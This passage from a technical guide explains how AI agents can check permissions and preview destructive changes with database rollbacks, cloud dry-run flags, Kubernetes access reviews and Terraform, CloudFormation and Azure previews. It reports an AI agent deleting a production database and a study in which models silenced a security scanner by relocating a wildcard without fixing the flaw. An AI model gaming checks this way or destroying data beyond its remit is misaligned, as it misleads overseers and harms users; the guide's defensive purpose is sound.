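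The row count covers only the table named in the command. If deleting a session automatically deletes related rows in other tables, the agent has to count those separately before it rolls back.

All four lines must also go through the same connection. Many agent tools open a new connection for each call, and PostgreSQL commits a statement immediately unless a transaction is open on that connection. With such a tool, an agent that sent `BEGIN` in one call and `DELETE` in the next would delete the rows permanently, and its `ROLLBACK` would do nothing.

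Some effects remain after a successful rollback. PostgreSQL numbers new rows from counters called sequences. According to Crunchy Data's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, from the PostgreSQL manual, the database does not reclaim a number if the transaction that took it later aborts. If the `sessions` table had a trigger, code that runs automatically on each deletion, and the trigger wrote a numbered log entry, the rollback would remove the log entries but not restore the 48,210 numbers they used.

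Gaps in the numbering are usually harmless, but resetting the counter can make later insertions fail. A counter value set with `setval` takes effect for other transactions immediately, and a rollback doesn't undo it. If the agent rehearses a script that empties a table and sets its counter back to 1, the rollback restores the old rows but not the old counter. The application's next insertions will then reuse numbers that existing rows already have, and they will fail if the column requires unique numbers.

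A second problem is that the deletion locks each affected row until the transaction ends, so anyone else who tries to update one of those rows has to wait. Rolling back releases the locks, but by then other requests may have been delayed or timed out. This hardly matters for a script that finishes in milliseconds, but an agent that leaves the transaction open while it writes a question to its user or waits for the reply could hold up part of a live system for minutes.

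The database also can't undo changes in outside systems. If the trigger sends a web request to close an account at a billing service, the account may already be closed by the time the agent rolls back. An agent would need to check the table for triggers before rehearsing a deletion on a live database. Rehearsing on a copy is safer if the copy can't reach the outside services.

A dry run that ends in a rollback can also miss failures. PostgreSQL lets a designer postpone some consistency checks until `COMMIT`, which the dry run never executes, so a deletion that would break one of these rules appears to succeed. Running `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before the rollback makes PostgreSQL check the rules early.

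### Missing and ignored flags

Many operations have no dry run, and these can include the most destructive ones. AWS's *Testing your permissions* lists 15 operations in its key management service that accept the flag, such as encrypting, decrypting and revoking access to a key. None of them deletes a key, although deleting one can make everything encrypted with it unreadable.

Amazon Kinesis had no dry run until September 1, 2026. Classmethod explains that users previously had to test permissions by sending a request designed to fail, such as a record over the size limit. If AWS raised the limit, that request could succeed and write a record to a production stream, where users can't delete individual records. An agent that improvises such a test runs the same risk. Classmethod's tester made 176 dry runs with the new flag and found the stream still empty afterwards.

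It is worse if a server accepts the flag and ignores it. OpenStack, open-source software for running a private cloud, offers an EC2-compatible interface, but its *EC2 API* states that the interface does not support the `DryRun` option. EC2 has an `UnknownParameter` error for requests with a parameter it doesn't recognise. A compatible server without that safeguard could ignore `DryRun=true` in a `DeleteVolume` request and delete the volume.

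The safest first step for an agent is to read the documentation, which sends nothing to the service. The help text for an AWS command lists `--dry-run` if the installed version supports it. In PowerShell, according to Adam the Automator, `Get-Command <command name> -Syntax` shows whether `-WhatIf` is available. The agent then has to read the flag's description to learn whether it checks permissions, parameters or capacity. Help text describes only the command-line tool, so the AWS tool would still list `--dry-run` if an administrator had pointed it at an OpenStack server.

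If the documentation leaves any doubt, the agent can create a disposable resource on the same server, send a destructive request for that resource with the dry-run flag, and check whether the resource still exists. This tests one operation on one server, so it is weak evidence of how a flag with the same name behaves on another operation.

Dry runs also use up quotas. AWS Key Management Service bills them as ordinary requests, counts them against the same limits and records them in the account's log. Kinesis limits dry runs to one per second per stream. When Classmethod sent 60 dry runs, 12 at a time, 28 returned throttling errors, though 60 real writes under the same conditions all succeeded. A harness that adds a dry run before every call needs to retry throttled requests after a pause.

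A harness also needs to check the flag's value. The AWS tool accepts `--no-dry-run` as well as `--dry-run`, and Marquette (2020) shows that PowerShell accepts `-WhatIf:` followed by a variable, which may be false. A harness that approves any command containing "dry-run" or "-WhatIf" would approve `--no-dry-run` and a false `-WhatIf`, both of which carry out the real action.

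## Kubernetes access checks and server-side dry runs

AWS's `DryRun` flag checks different things in different services, and some operations don't accept it. Kubernetes is more consistent because every change to a cluster goes through one program, the API server, which has one permission check and one dry-run mode for almost every kind of object. But the API server mainly keeps records that other programs act on afterwards, and neither the permission check nor the dry run covers what those programs do.

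### From a request to a running program

Kubernetes calls its records objects. A Deployment, for example, is an object that specifies a program and how many pods should run it. Users and agents usually change objects with `kubectl`, Kubernetes' command-line tool. A request to change an object goes through these stages:

1. Authentication: the server matches the credentials to a principal.
2. Authorization: the server decides whether that principal may perform the action.
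3. Mutating admission: modules can alter the object, for instance to fill in a missing setting.
4. Validation: the server checks the altered object against the rules for its type.
5. Validating admission: modules can reject the object but no longer alter it.
6. Storage: the server writes the object to its database, etcd.

Programs called controllers, which watch the stored objects, then try to make the cluster match them. For a new Deployment, controllers create the pods, and a scheduler picks a machine for each pod.

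Kubernetes authorizes a request using the principal and its groups, the verb (such as "create" or "delete"), the resource's type, name and namespace, and a few similar facts, but not the contents of the object. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a proposal to change this, lists the reasons for the current design. If the server decoded every object before authorization, people with no permissions could waste its memory and processor time. Mutating admission may also alter the object after authorization, so the decision could rest on the wrong version.

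Kubernetes therefore checks rules about a request's contents during admission. Some admission modules are part of the server, while others are webhooks, separate programs that the server calls over the network. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the server sends the webhook a copy of the request, and the webhook replies with `allowed` set to true or false, and optionally with changes to the object. Requests that only read objects skip admission.

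### Checking one permission

The quickest permission check is a single command:

```
kubectl auth can-i delete deployments --namespace dev
```

To get the answer, `kubectl` sends the server an object called a SelfSubjectAccessReview:

```yaml
apiVersion: authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: SelfSubjectAccessReview
spec:
  resourceAttributes:
    namespace: dev
    verb: delete
    group: apps
    resource: deployments
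```

The server returns the same object with the result added:

```yaml
status:
  allowed: true
  denied: false
```

Unlike AWS's simulator, this check uses the live authorization system and the caller's own credentials. The query is technically a "create" request, although the server doesn't store it, so a harness that blocks every "create" request would also block this harmless check.

The reply has two fields, `allowed` and `denied`, because a cluster can have several authorizers. Kubernetes checks them in order and uses the first decision to allow or deny the request. If no authorizer does either, the server refuses the request. The usual authorizer, role-based access control (RBAC), has rules that allow actions but none that deny them, so a refusal in an RBAC cluster normally has both fields set to false. A harness should therefore read `allowed`, since `denied: false` doesn't mean the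 request is permitted.

The query must also match the planned request closely. Each row below describes a different principal in a cluster that uses RBAC, and the rows follow the command syntax in Kubernetes' *kubectl auth*.

| Arguments to `kubectl auth can-i` | Answer | What the principal can actually do |
|---|---|---|
| `delete configmaps --all-namespaces` | no | Delete them in the namespace `dev` |
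| `delete configmaps -n dev` | no | Delete the one named `feature-flags` |
| `delete pods -n dev` | no | Delete all the pods in `dev` with one request |
| `patch deployments -n dev` | no | Reduce a Deployment to zero pods |
| `get pods/log -n dev` | yes | Read the pods but not their logs |

The first query covers all namespaces, which requires a cluster-wide permission. The second principal's rule covers only one named ConfigMap, an object that holds settings, so the query has to include the name (`configmaps/feature-flags`). The third principal has the verb `deletecollection`, which Kubernetes treats as separate from `delete`.

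The last two rows involve subresources, which are parts of an object that have their own permissions. A Deployment's `scale` subresource sets its number of pods, so a principal who can change only that subresource can still shut the application down. Checking for this permission requires the flag `--subresource=scale`. Subresources have a slash in RBAC rules, as in `pods/log`, but `can-i` treats whatever follows the slash as an object's name. The last query therefore checks whether the principal may read a pod named "log".

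Four of these five mistakes produce a false "denied", the more dangerous kind of error. Before a destructive command runs, a harness could build the query by copying the verb, name, namespace and subresource from the request, instead of having the agent write it.

A harness or administrator can also check another identity's access with `--as`, if they have permission to impersonate it. For example, `kubectl auth can-i list secrets --namespace dev --as dave` checks whether Dave may list the secrets in `dev`. But Kubernetes doesn't store user records, so it can't look up which groups Dave belongs to. If his access comes from a group, the answer will be "no" unless the caller adds the group with `--as-group`. An agent that isn't sure which identity it is using can run `kubectl auth whoami`, which prints the username and groups.

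### Listing permissions

An agent can fetch all its permissions in one namespace at the start of a task by running `kubectl auth can-i --list --namespace=dev`, which uses a SelfSubjectRulesReview object.

The list of a user's permissions can be incomplete. Kubernetes' *SelfSubjectRulesReview* recommends using it to show or hide buttons in an interface and to give users a quick idea of their access. It warns against using the list in other systems to make authorization decisions, partly because a saved copy can still include permissions that an administrator has since revoked.

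The reply has a field called `incomplete` and sometimes an error message. When the field is true, the usual cause is an external authorizer that can decide individual requests but can't list its rules. Kubernetes' *SubjectRulesReviewStatus* explains that a listed permission can be relied on even if the list is incomplete, because authorization rules only add permissions. If a permission is missing from an incomplete list, an agent can't tell whether it has that permission.

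The list of allowed actions may include some that the server would refuse. RBAC rules only add permissions, but an outside authorizer can also deny a request, and its denial would presumably override an RBAC rule if the server consults it first. A `can-i` query for the specific action goes through the authorizers in order, so it is the better check just before a deletion.

### When a "yes" ends in rejection

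An administrator may want to let an agent create storage in the namespace `dev`, but only of the cheap class, which is also named `dev`. Applications in Kubernetes request storage through a persistent volume claim, an object that specifies the size and class of disk they need. RBAC rules can't refer to the class because it is part of the object's contents. The administrator therefore has to let the agent create any claim, then add an admission policy that rejects claims for any class other than `dev`.

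The agent checks its access:

```
kubectl auth can-i create persistentvolumeclaims --namespace dev
yes
```

It then submits a claim with the class `prod`, and the server rejects it. The "yes" was correct, since the agent may create volume claims, but it didn't cover this claim. As Käldström notes, an access review doesn't show conditions like this, and users discover them only when they send a request.

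A webhook's rejection may look like a missing permission, because the webhook can choose its own status code and message. One of Kubernetes' samples returns 403, the code for an authorization failure, with the message "You cannot do this because it is Tuesday and your name starts with A". An agent that reads only the code might ask its user for more access when it needed to change one line of the object.

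Käldström's proposal would add a third kind of answer. The authorizer would work out as much of each policy as it could from the outline of the request and return the rest as a condition. Suppose the policy is:

```
user == "alice" and verb == "create"
  and resource == "persistentvolumeclaims"
  and object.spec.storageClassName == "dev"
```

When Alice asks to create a claim, the first three parts are true, so only the condition `object.spec.storageClassName == "dev"` remains. The server would test it at admission, once it had the final object. When Eve asks, the first part is false, so the whole policy is false and the server can refuse her immediately. With `can-i`, Alice could see the condition before writing the object. Some authorizers might return only a label such as `policy16`, in which case she would know that a condition existed but not what it was.

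The proposal could also limit who can use access reviews to investigate other people's permissions. One of its use cases is to let a user run them only for certain other users.

The proposal scheduled an alpha version for Kubernetes 1.37, which was released in August 2026. Kubernetes' draft documentation for that version marks the feature as disabled by default. For now, an agent should expect a plain "yes" from most clusters and use a dry run to find out whether a request would pass admission.

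### Client-side and server-side dry runs

`kubectl` has two dry-run modes. With `--dry-run=client`, it prints the object it would send but doesn't send it. With `--dry-run=server`, it sends the real request with the parameter `dryRun=All`, and the server runs every stage of processing the request except storage.

Suppose an agent submits a Deployment that specifies one pod, in a cluster where a mutating webhook raises the number to three. A client-side dry run prints the Deployment with one pod, while a server-side dry run returns it with three, as the server would store it. If a validating webhook rejects the Deployment because it lacks an owner's name, only the server-side dry run returns the error. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* gives the reason for building the server-side version as the local dry run's lack of server validation and admission modules.

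A server-side dry run can return hundreds of lines for a large object, so a small change is easy to miss. `kubectl diff` compares the live object with the dry-run result and prints only the differences. This previews the changes to a single object, including any made by webhooks.

Kubernetes' KEP-576 requires a dry run to behave as much like the real request as possible. A dry run that creates an object that already exists returns the error `AlreadyExists`, and one that updates a missing object returns `NotFound`. A successful dry run returns the normal status code, so an agent reading its own log could mistake a dry run for a real change. EC2's `DryRun`, by contrast, returns an error even when the check passes.

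Some values in a dry run's reply will not match those in the real request's reply. Kubernetes' *API Overview* lists among them randomly generated names, unique identifiers, and the network addresses and ports that the server assigns. An agent that copied a generated name from a dry run into its next command would probably refer to an object that doesn't exist.

Three spellings of the flag are traps:

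- `?dryRun` with no value, in a direct call to the API, is a real request. Only `dryRun=All` starts a dry run.
- `--dry-run=none` in `kubectl` also carries out the request.
- `--dry-run` with no value is an old form that meant the client-side check. KEP-576 planned to phase it out, so depending on the version, an agent that copies it from an old tutorial may get the weaker check or an error.

A server-side dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so it tests those permissions too. This also means an administrator can't use RBAC to let an agent rehearse a deletion without letting it delete. However, the copy of the request that an admission webhook receives includes a `dryRun` field, so a policy could reject every change from the agent's account unless that field is true. The agent could then rehearse its changes and leave a person or another program to make them.

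### Webhooks that have to declare their side effects

Admission modules can make changes of their own, so running them during a dry run can have side effects. For example, when someone creates a pod, the built-in quota module deducts it from the namespace's remaining allowance. If it did the same in a dry run, an agent could use up the quota without creating anything. KEP-576 required developers to check the built-in modules and fix any with such side effects, and all of them now support dry runs.

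The developers could not do this for webhooks, which anyone can write. Each webhook's configuration therefore has to declare its side effects in its `sideEffects` field. `None` means calling the webhook never changes anything else. `NoneOnDryRun` means it may change something else, but not when the request is a dry run. (KEP-576 had proposed a true-or-false field called `dryRunnable`.) If a dry run would reach a webhook without a suitable declaration, the server refuses the whole request without calling the webhook.

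Users of Elastic Cloud on Kubernetes (ECK) ran into this rule. ECK is an operator, a controller that manages a particular application, in this case mainly the search database Elasticsearch. In a thread on Elastic's forum, *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user reported that dry runs failed with a `BadRequest` error. According to the error message, one of Elastic's webhooks "does not support dry run".

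The user listed the declarations for Elastic's nine webhooks, and all were "Unknown". Someone in the thread traced this to the installation file, which Elastic had written to work on every version of Kubernetes it supported, including some too old to have the field. Users who installed the operator with Helm, a packaging tool, got the correct value on clusters that supported it. Everyone else had to edit the configuration by hand.

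So the webhooks needed only a correct declaration, with no change to their code. Until they had it, nobody using that installation could dry-run changes to the resources the webhooks checked. An agent can't conclude from this error that the server would refuse its planned change or that the change is safe. A harness should record the result as "unknown" and monitor what the agent does next, since an agent that can't dry-run a command may simply run it.

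### A false declaration

The server can't verify a webhook's declaration about its side effects. A Kubernetes dry run is supposed to have none, but for webhooks this depends on the declaration having been accurate when it was written and still matching the code.

Suppose a company has a validating webhook that closes a team's account with an outside billing service whenever someone deletes the team's namespace. Its author meets the same error as the ECK user and gets rid of it by setting `sideEffects` to `None`. Later, an agent runs:

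```
kubectl delete namespace team-a --dry-run=server
```

The server reads the declaration and sends the webhook the request with `dryRun` set to true. The webhook's code ignores that field, closes the billing account, and allows the deletion. The server then reports success without saving the deletion. The dry run leaves the namespace untouched, but the team has lost its billing account.

The webhook's configuration should have declared `NoneOnDryRun`, and its code should have skipped the call to the billing service when `dryRun` was true. Kubernetes also tells webhook authors to pair any webhook that has side effects with a controller that regularly corrects them, because even a real request can fail after the webhook has approved it. Such a controller might detect that the namespace still exists and reopen the account. It couldn't correct an irreversible effect, such as an email to the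 team's customers.

An agent with permission to read webhook configurations can look up a webhook's declaration about side effects but can't tell whether it is true. An administrator can test the declaration by running a few dry runs in a disposable cluster and looking for changes in outside systems.

A webhook that can recognise dry runs could be written to approve them all immediately. This would avoid side effects, but an agent's dry run would pass even though the real request might be rejected.

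### Webhooks that fail

A dry run can also differ from the real request because a webhook is down for one of them. The `failurePolicy` setting controls what the server does when it gets no proper response from the webhook. The default, `Fail`, rejects the request, while `Ignore` lets it continue as though the webhook did not exist. The server waits ten seconds for a reply by default.

If a webhook's failure policy is `Ignore`, relying on a dry run's denial can be dangerous, even when the denial is correct. Suppose a webhook protects production namespaces from deletion. An agent tries deleting one in a dry run, and the webhook rejects the request. The agent concludes that the deletion can't happen, so it runs the real command to capture the full error for its user. If the webhook has crashed in the meantime, the server skips the check and deletes the namespace.

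An agent with enough permissions could also remove the protection, because administrators normally define webhooks and admission policies as objects in the same cluster. An optional feature, which moved to beta in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026), reduces this risk by letting administrators load admission rules from files on the server's disk. These rules apply from the moment the server starts and can protect other admission rules from changes through the API.

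### After the server stores the object

A server-side dry run stops just before the object is stored, so no controller acts on the object. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from Knative, a project that runs web services on Kubernetes, lists some of the consequences: no pods start, nothing tests whether the program becomes ready, and Knative doesn't contact the registry that holds the program's image (the packaged copy that a pod downloads). An agent could therefore misspell the image's name and still get a successful dry run.

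The checks also don't test whether a pod can be scheduled. A pod that requests more memory than any machine has free can pass every check, because the server will still store it. The pod then waits, possibly forever, for a machine with enough free memory.

When an agent does a dry run of a Deployment, the server runs admission only on the Deployment object. After a real request, controllers would create the pods through separate requests, each of which would go through admission. A webhook that checks only pods is therefore not called during the dry run, but it could later reject every pod and leave the Deployment with none running.

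Dry runs can also fail when the real change would succeed. Suppose an agent dry-runs a file that creates a namespace and then puts a Deployment in it. The server doesn't store the namespace during a dry run, so the Deployment fails with a "not found" error. The agent would have to create the namespace for real first, or accept that it can dry-run only part of the file.

With deletions, the main danger is that removing one object can remove many others. This happens in several ways:

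- Deleting a namespace deletes everything inside it.
- An object can name another object as its owner. When the owner goes, a controller called the garbage collector normally deletes whatever it owned.
- Operators add their own types of object, known as custom resources. Deleting the definition of a type deletes every object of that type in the whole cluster.

A finalizer is an entry on an object that stops the server from removing it until a controller has finished cleaning up. When an agent deletes such an object, the server marks it for deletion. The controller then does the cleanup and removes the entry, which allows the server to remove the object. The cleanup may be the most destructive part of the deletion. For example, an operator for cloud databases might delete the actual database at this point. A dry run never sets the mark, so it doesn't trigger the cleanup or show the agent what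 the cleanup would do. If the controller is no longer running, a real deletion can leave the object marked for deletion indefinitely.

The agent can at least read an object's finalizers and the owner references on other objects beforehand. A finalizer's name usually indicates which controller added it, but not what that controller will do.

### An example: deleting an old namespace

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove unused namespaces. One candidate is `old-reports`. Its team shut down the application last year but kept the data, which is on an AWS disk. The only object in the namespace that refers to the data is a persistent volume claim named `reports-db`.

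The agent has permission to delete namespaces, but it may not delete volume claims in `old-reports`, and its AWS credentials don't let it delete disks. It is careful and runs five checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| `kubectl auth can-i delete namespaces/old-reports` | `yes` |
| `kubectl delete namespace old-reports --dry-run=server` | Success |
| `kubectl get all --namespace old-reports` | No resources found |
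| `kubectl auth can-i delete persistentvolumeclaims --namespace old-reports` | `no` |
| An EC2 dry run of deleting the disk | `UnauthorizedOperation` |

Every result is correct. The agent is allowed to delete the namespace, and the server would accept the request. Despite its name, `kubectl get all` lists only some common resource types, such as pods and Deployments, and leaves out volume claims. The last two results seem to show that the agent couldn't destroy the data even by accident.

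When the agent deletes the namespace, the server marks it for deletion and a controller begins to remove everything inside. Kubernetes' *API concepts* states that deleting a namespace also deletes the objects that belong to it. The controller uses its own permissions, so it deletes `reports-db` even though the agent lacked permission to do so.

The disk's fate depends on the reclaim policy of the persistent volume, the object that represents the disk. If the policy is `Retain`, the disk survives. If it is `Delete`, the usual default for disks that Kubernetes creates on demand, the cluster's storage software tells AWS to delete the disk, using its own AWS credentials, which permit the deletion. The data is then lost unless someone has a snapshot or the account keeps deleted volumes for a while.

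A permission check on the agent's own credentials could not have revealed this, because other programs carried out the harmful steps with other credentials. The dry run could not have revealed it either, since those programs act only on stored changes. Two read-only commands would have:

```
kubectl get persistentvolumeclaims --namespace old-reports
kubectl get persistentvolumes
```

The first lists `reports-db`, and the second lists the cluster's volumes with the claim and reclaim policy for each. The agent could then have asked whether anyone still needed the data, or asked an administrator to set the policy to `Retain` before the deletion.

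Persistent volumes don't belong to any namespace, so reading them requires a cluster-wide permission. An administrator who gave the agent as few permissions as possible might well have left it out.

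## Plans and previews of infrastructure changes

A Kubernetes dry run covers one object at a time, so the agent that deleted `old-reports` needed separate commands to find the disk behind the namespace. Infrastructure tools such as Terraform can preview changes to hundreds of resources at once because they keep a record of everything they manage. If that record is missing or belongs to another system, the preview will be misleading. In February 2026, an AI agent deleted a production database after a mix-up of this kind.

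### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform works out a plan from three inputs:

- The configuration is a set of files describing the resources that should exist.
- The state is Terraform's record of the objects it manages, with each one's identifier in the cloud.
- The refreshed view is what Terraform finds when it looks up those objects at the start of a plan.

The state connects a name in the configuration, such as `aws_ebs_volume.reports`, to one particular disk, such as `vol-0a1b2c3d`. During the refresh, Terraform looks up only the objects in the state and doesn't search the account for others. The plan for a single disk therefore depends on where the disk appears:

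| In the configuration | In the state | In the cloud | Terraform's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same settings | No change |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, with different settings | Update or replace the disk |
| Yes | Yes | No | Create the disk again |
| Yes | No | Yes | Create a second disk |
| No | Yes | Yes | Destroy the disk |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing; the disk doesn't appear in the plan |

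If the state file is missing, Terraform proposes to create resources that already exist. If the state file is replaced with another system's, Terraform proposes to destroy that system's resources because they aren't in the configuration. Both plans follow correctly from their inputs, so Terraform reports no error.

HashiCorp also describes a destroy mode, which proposes to destroy everything Terraform manages and leave the state empty. `terraform destroy` uses this mode, and `terraform plan -destroy` previews what that command would destroy.

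Some options make a Terraform plan less complete. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform doesn't check the current state of the real resources, so it ignores changes made outside Terraform and the plan may be wrong. With `-target`, it considers only the chosen resources and whatever they depend on. An agent that sees a short plan should check whether the command included either option.

### Reading a plan

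Suppose a user asks an agent to move a data disk to another data-centre zone. The agent changes one line of the configuration and runs `terraform plan`. Shortened a little, the output looks like this:

```
  # aws_ebs_volume.reports must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_ebs_volume" "reports" {
      ~ availability_zone = "eu-west-1a" -> "eu-west-1b" # forces replacement
      ~ id                = "vol-0a1b2c3d" -> (known after apply)
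        size              = 100
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A Terraform plan marks a creation with `+`, an update with `~`, a deletion with `-`, and a replacement with `-/+`. Replacements are one of the best reasons to read a plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a disk to another AWS zone, and the agent edits the zone in the configuration. AWS can't move disks between zones, so Terraform would delete the disk, along with its data, and create an empty one in the new zone. This wouldn't be visible from the edited line or a permission check. The plan's summary line counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion, so a harness can at least stop whenever the number of deletions isn't zero.

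The phrase "known after apply" marks a value that doesn't exist yet, here the identifier that AWS will give the new disk. Other resources may depend on such a value. For example, if an access policy included the new identifier, the plan might show the policy's whole text as "known after apply", and a reviewer couldn't check what the policy would permit.

Programs can request an exit code that distinguishes three outcomes: 0 for no changes, 1 for an error, and 2 for a successful plan with changes. A harness that treats every nonzero code as a failure would wrongly classify a successful plan with changes as failed.

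A plan can go out of date if someone changes the infrastructure after Terraform creates the plan. By default, `terraform apply` makes a new plan and asks for approval. A user can instead save a plan to a file and apply that file, so the approval applies to the specific changes in it. The file needs careful handling because it can contain passwords and other sensitive values in plain text, even if Terraform hides them on screen.

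### CloudFormation change sets and Azure what-if

CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure tool, manages resources in groups called stacks and builds each stack from a file called a template. Its preview is called a change set. According to AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets*, the user submits a modified template or new parameter values, and CloudFormation lists the resources it would add, modify or delete, with their properties before and after the change. It doesn't change the stack until someone executes the change set.

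AWS's *CreateChangeSet* describes a change set as a comparison with the stack's information. Based on that description, a standard change set could easily miss a change someone made to a resource by hand. Terraform's refresh would normally find such a change.

If one resource refers to another that CloudFormation might replace, CloudFormation can't predict whether the reference will change, so it labels the entry "Dynamic". AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* also explains that a new parameter value produces two entries for every resource that uses it. An agent that counts entries would therefore overestimate the number of affected resources.

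CloudFormation also checks for some common causes of failure when it creates a change set. AWS's *Validate stack deployments* lists invalid properties, name conflicts with existing resources, and storage buckets that the update would delete but that still contain files. AWS's page on updating stacks also lists service quotas. The checks skip many resource types, including access roles, encryption keys, firewall rules and shared file systems. AWS doesn't list a check of the caller's write permissions.

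An invalid property or a name conflict blocks the change set, but a bucket with files in it produces only a warning. AWS warns about the bucket because deleting it would probably fail. An agent trying to clear the warning might empty the bucket, and then the deletion would succeed.

Azure's preview, called what-if, predicts how deploying an ARM or Bicep template would change each resource. Running it requires the same permissions as a deployment, including write access to the resources, so an agent with read-only access normally can't run a what-if, though it can usually run a Terraform plan. Newer versions of Azure's tools let the caller choose how thoroughly Azure validates the template, so two successful what-ifs may have involved different checks.

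Terraform leaves a resource alone if it is in neither the configuration nor the state. Azure's "complete" deployment mode deletes existing resources that are not in the template. According to Microsoft's *Predict what a deployment will do by using what-if*, the preview reports these deletions, but an agent needs to run it in the same mode as the deployment to see them.

A what-if result can leave out resources or changes in several ways:

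- Azure expands templates inside other templates only up to 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes. Microsoft labels everything after that "Ignore". The same label also marks existing resources that a deployment would leave alone, so an agent could mistake "not examined" for "not affected".
- The caller can exclude types of change from the result. Microsoft includes "Delete" among the types that the caller can exclude.
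- Documentation from January 2025 warns that resources deployed through links to other templates don't appear at all, according to Microsoft.

What-if can also predict changes that would not happen. Microsoft (2020) acknowledged this "noise" in the results for some resource types. That was almost six years ago, and the company was already working on the problem. Where noise remains, people and agents will tend to learn to skim the list.

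| | Terraform plan | CloudFormation change set | Azure what-if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Configuration and state | New template or parameter values | ARM template or Bicep file |
| Compared with | Live settings of the objects in the state | AWS's information about the stack | Existing resources |
| Output | Create, update, replace, destroy | Add, modify, delete, with some changes marked "Dynamic" | Create, Delete, Deploy, Ignore, Modify, NoChange, Unsupported |
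| Main blind spots | Objects missing from the state; values known after apply | References it can't resolve; failures during execution; resource types it doesn't validate | Nested templates beyond the limits; linked templates |

### Why `apply` can fail after a successful plan

A plan largely leaves write permissions untested. The refresh shows only that the credentials can read the objects in the state, so a missing write permission usually goes unnoticed until `apply` sends the real requests. Several other problems also appear only then:

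- The account may have reached a quota.
- Another resource may already have the name. Names of S3 buckets normally have to be unique across all AWS customers, so the conflict may be with a stranger's bucket.
- The provider, the plugin that turns Terraform's actions into requests to a particular cloud, may accept a combination of settings that the cloud rejects.
- The cloud may protect a resource from deletion even though the plan lists it for destruction.

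*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Terraform has no built-in rollback, so a deployment that fails partway through can leave some resources in place and others missing.

This is especially dangerous for replacements, because Terraform normally destroys the old resource before it creates the new one. Suppose the agent moving the data disk has permission to delete disks but not to create them in the new zone. The plan succeeds, `apply` deletes the disk, and then AWS rejects the request to create its replacement. The plan showed the deletion, and an EC2 dry run of the creation request would have shown the missing permission, so an agent would need both checks.

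### How often generated configurations pass

The most useful figure would be how often `apply` fails after a plan succeeds with real credentials. Three studies of code written by language models measured related things, but none gives it.

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) asked three models for minimal repairs to problems that a security scanner had flagged in Terraform files. It tested 96 repairs per model, 28 to files with a deliberately inserted defect and 68 to files from public GitHub projects. The tests included `terraform validate`, which checks a configuration's structure, and `terraform plan` with fake credentials and no contact with a cloud, but not `terraform apply`.

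| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner no longer reports the original problem | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| The scanner reports no problems at all | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| `terraform validate` succeeds | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| `terraform plan` succeeds | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| The plan is comparable with one for the original file | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

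Planning was a harder test than validation, but many of the failures had little to do with the repairs. For Gemini, 82.1% of the repairs to files with inserted defects reached the comparison, against 20.6% of those from real projects. Many of the real projects couldn't produce a plan even before the repair, because the sandbox couldn't load their dependencies. When Alsaid and colleagues added some of the missing setup, the share for real projects rose to 66.2%, so a failed plan in a sandbox may reflect missing setup rather than a bad repair.

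A Terraform plan made without contacting the cloud provider can show that a configuration is complete enough for Terraform to process, and which resources it describes. It can't show whether the credentials work, whether a name is free, or how the change would affect existing resources, which are the main things to check with a plan before an agent changes a live system.

Human reviewers then judged the repairs that had comparable plans. Ten of Gemini's 14 repairs from real projects had removed the scanner's warning without fixing the weakness. Nine of those 10 involved the same scanner rule, about access policies that apply to every resource. The model had moved the wildcard `*` to a place the scanner didn't check, and the policy still applied to everything.

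The 71% failure rate is probably not typical, because the sample is small, one rule dominates it, and the reviewers found no such cases among 31 Gemini repairs from the run with extra setup. But all 10 unsafe repairs produced a valid plan, so a harness that checked only whether `terraform plan` succeeded would have accepted them all. The plans did contain the evidence. Alsaid and colleagues wrote a short filter that searches a plan for wildcards in access policies, and it catches all nine.

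*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven somewhat newer models. Each model wrote 510 configurations across 17 AWS scenarios involving storage, encryption keys and networks. Among the configurations that passed `terraform validate`, a plan succeeded for 73.1% of GPT-5.4's, 75.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 88.5% of Claude Opus 4's.

Most of the failures were minor. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 failed plans stopped because a variable had no value, which an agent can fix by supplying one. For three of the models, adding an example configuration to the prompt reduced the number of successful plans by 37 to 52 each, because the models copied the example in declaring variables without default values. The success rate of plans therefore depends partly on coding style.

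Only Zhang and colleagues deployed anything. They gave six models 153 CloudFormation tasks and tested each resulting template in three stages: a format check, a check against CloudFormation's rules, and a live deployment in an AWS test account. Of the templates that passed the first two stages, 42.7% failed to deploy.

The exact figure is out of date because the models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3) are well behind current ones. It also doesn't measure what a preview would miss, because the first two stages used text checkers, not change sets. A change set would probably have caught many cases of the most common error, a parameter with no value. But the test account started empty with default quotas, and name conflicts and exhausted quotas would be more likely in an account with years of existing resources.

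Depending on the model, 20.8% to 30.2% of templates deployed successfully on the first attempt, and 55.2% to 95.5% did so within 15 attempts when the model received error messages as feedback. The models therefore relied on failed deployments to fix many templates, which is fine in a disposable account but a poor way to find mistakes in production.

Deployment also did not show whether the result was what the user wanted. An expert listed the resources and settings required for 51 of the tasks, and on average only 25.2% of the models' final templates contained all of them.

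### The DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free courses in data and machine learning. Its course platform ran on AWS, was managed with Terraform, and held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* is the main account of how the platform disappeared. He gave more details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

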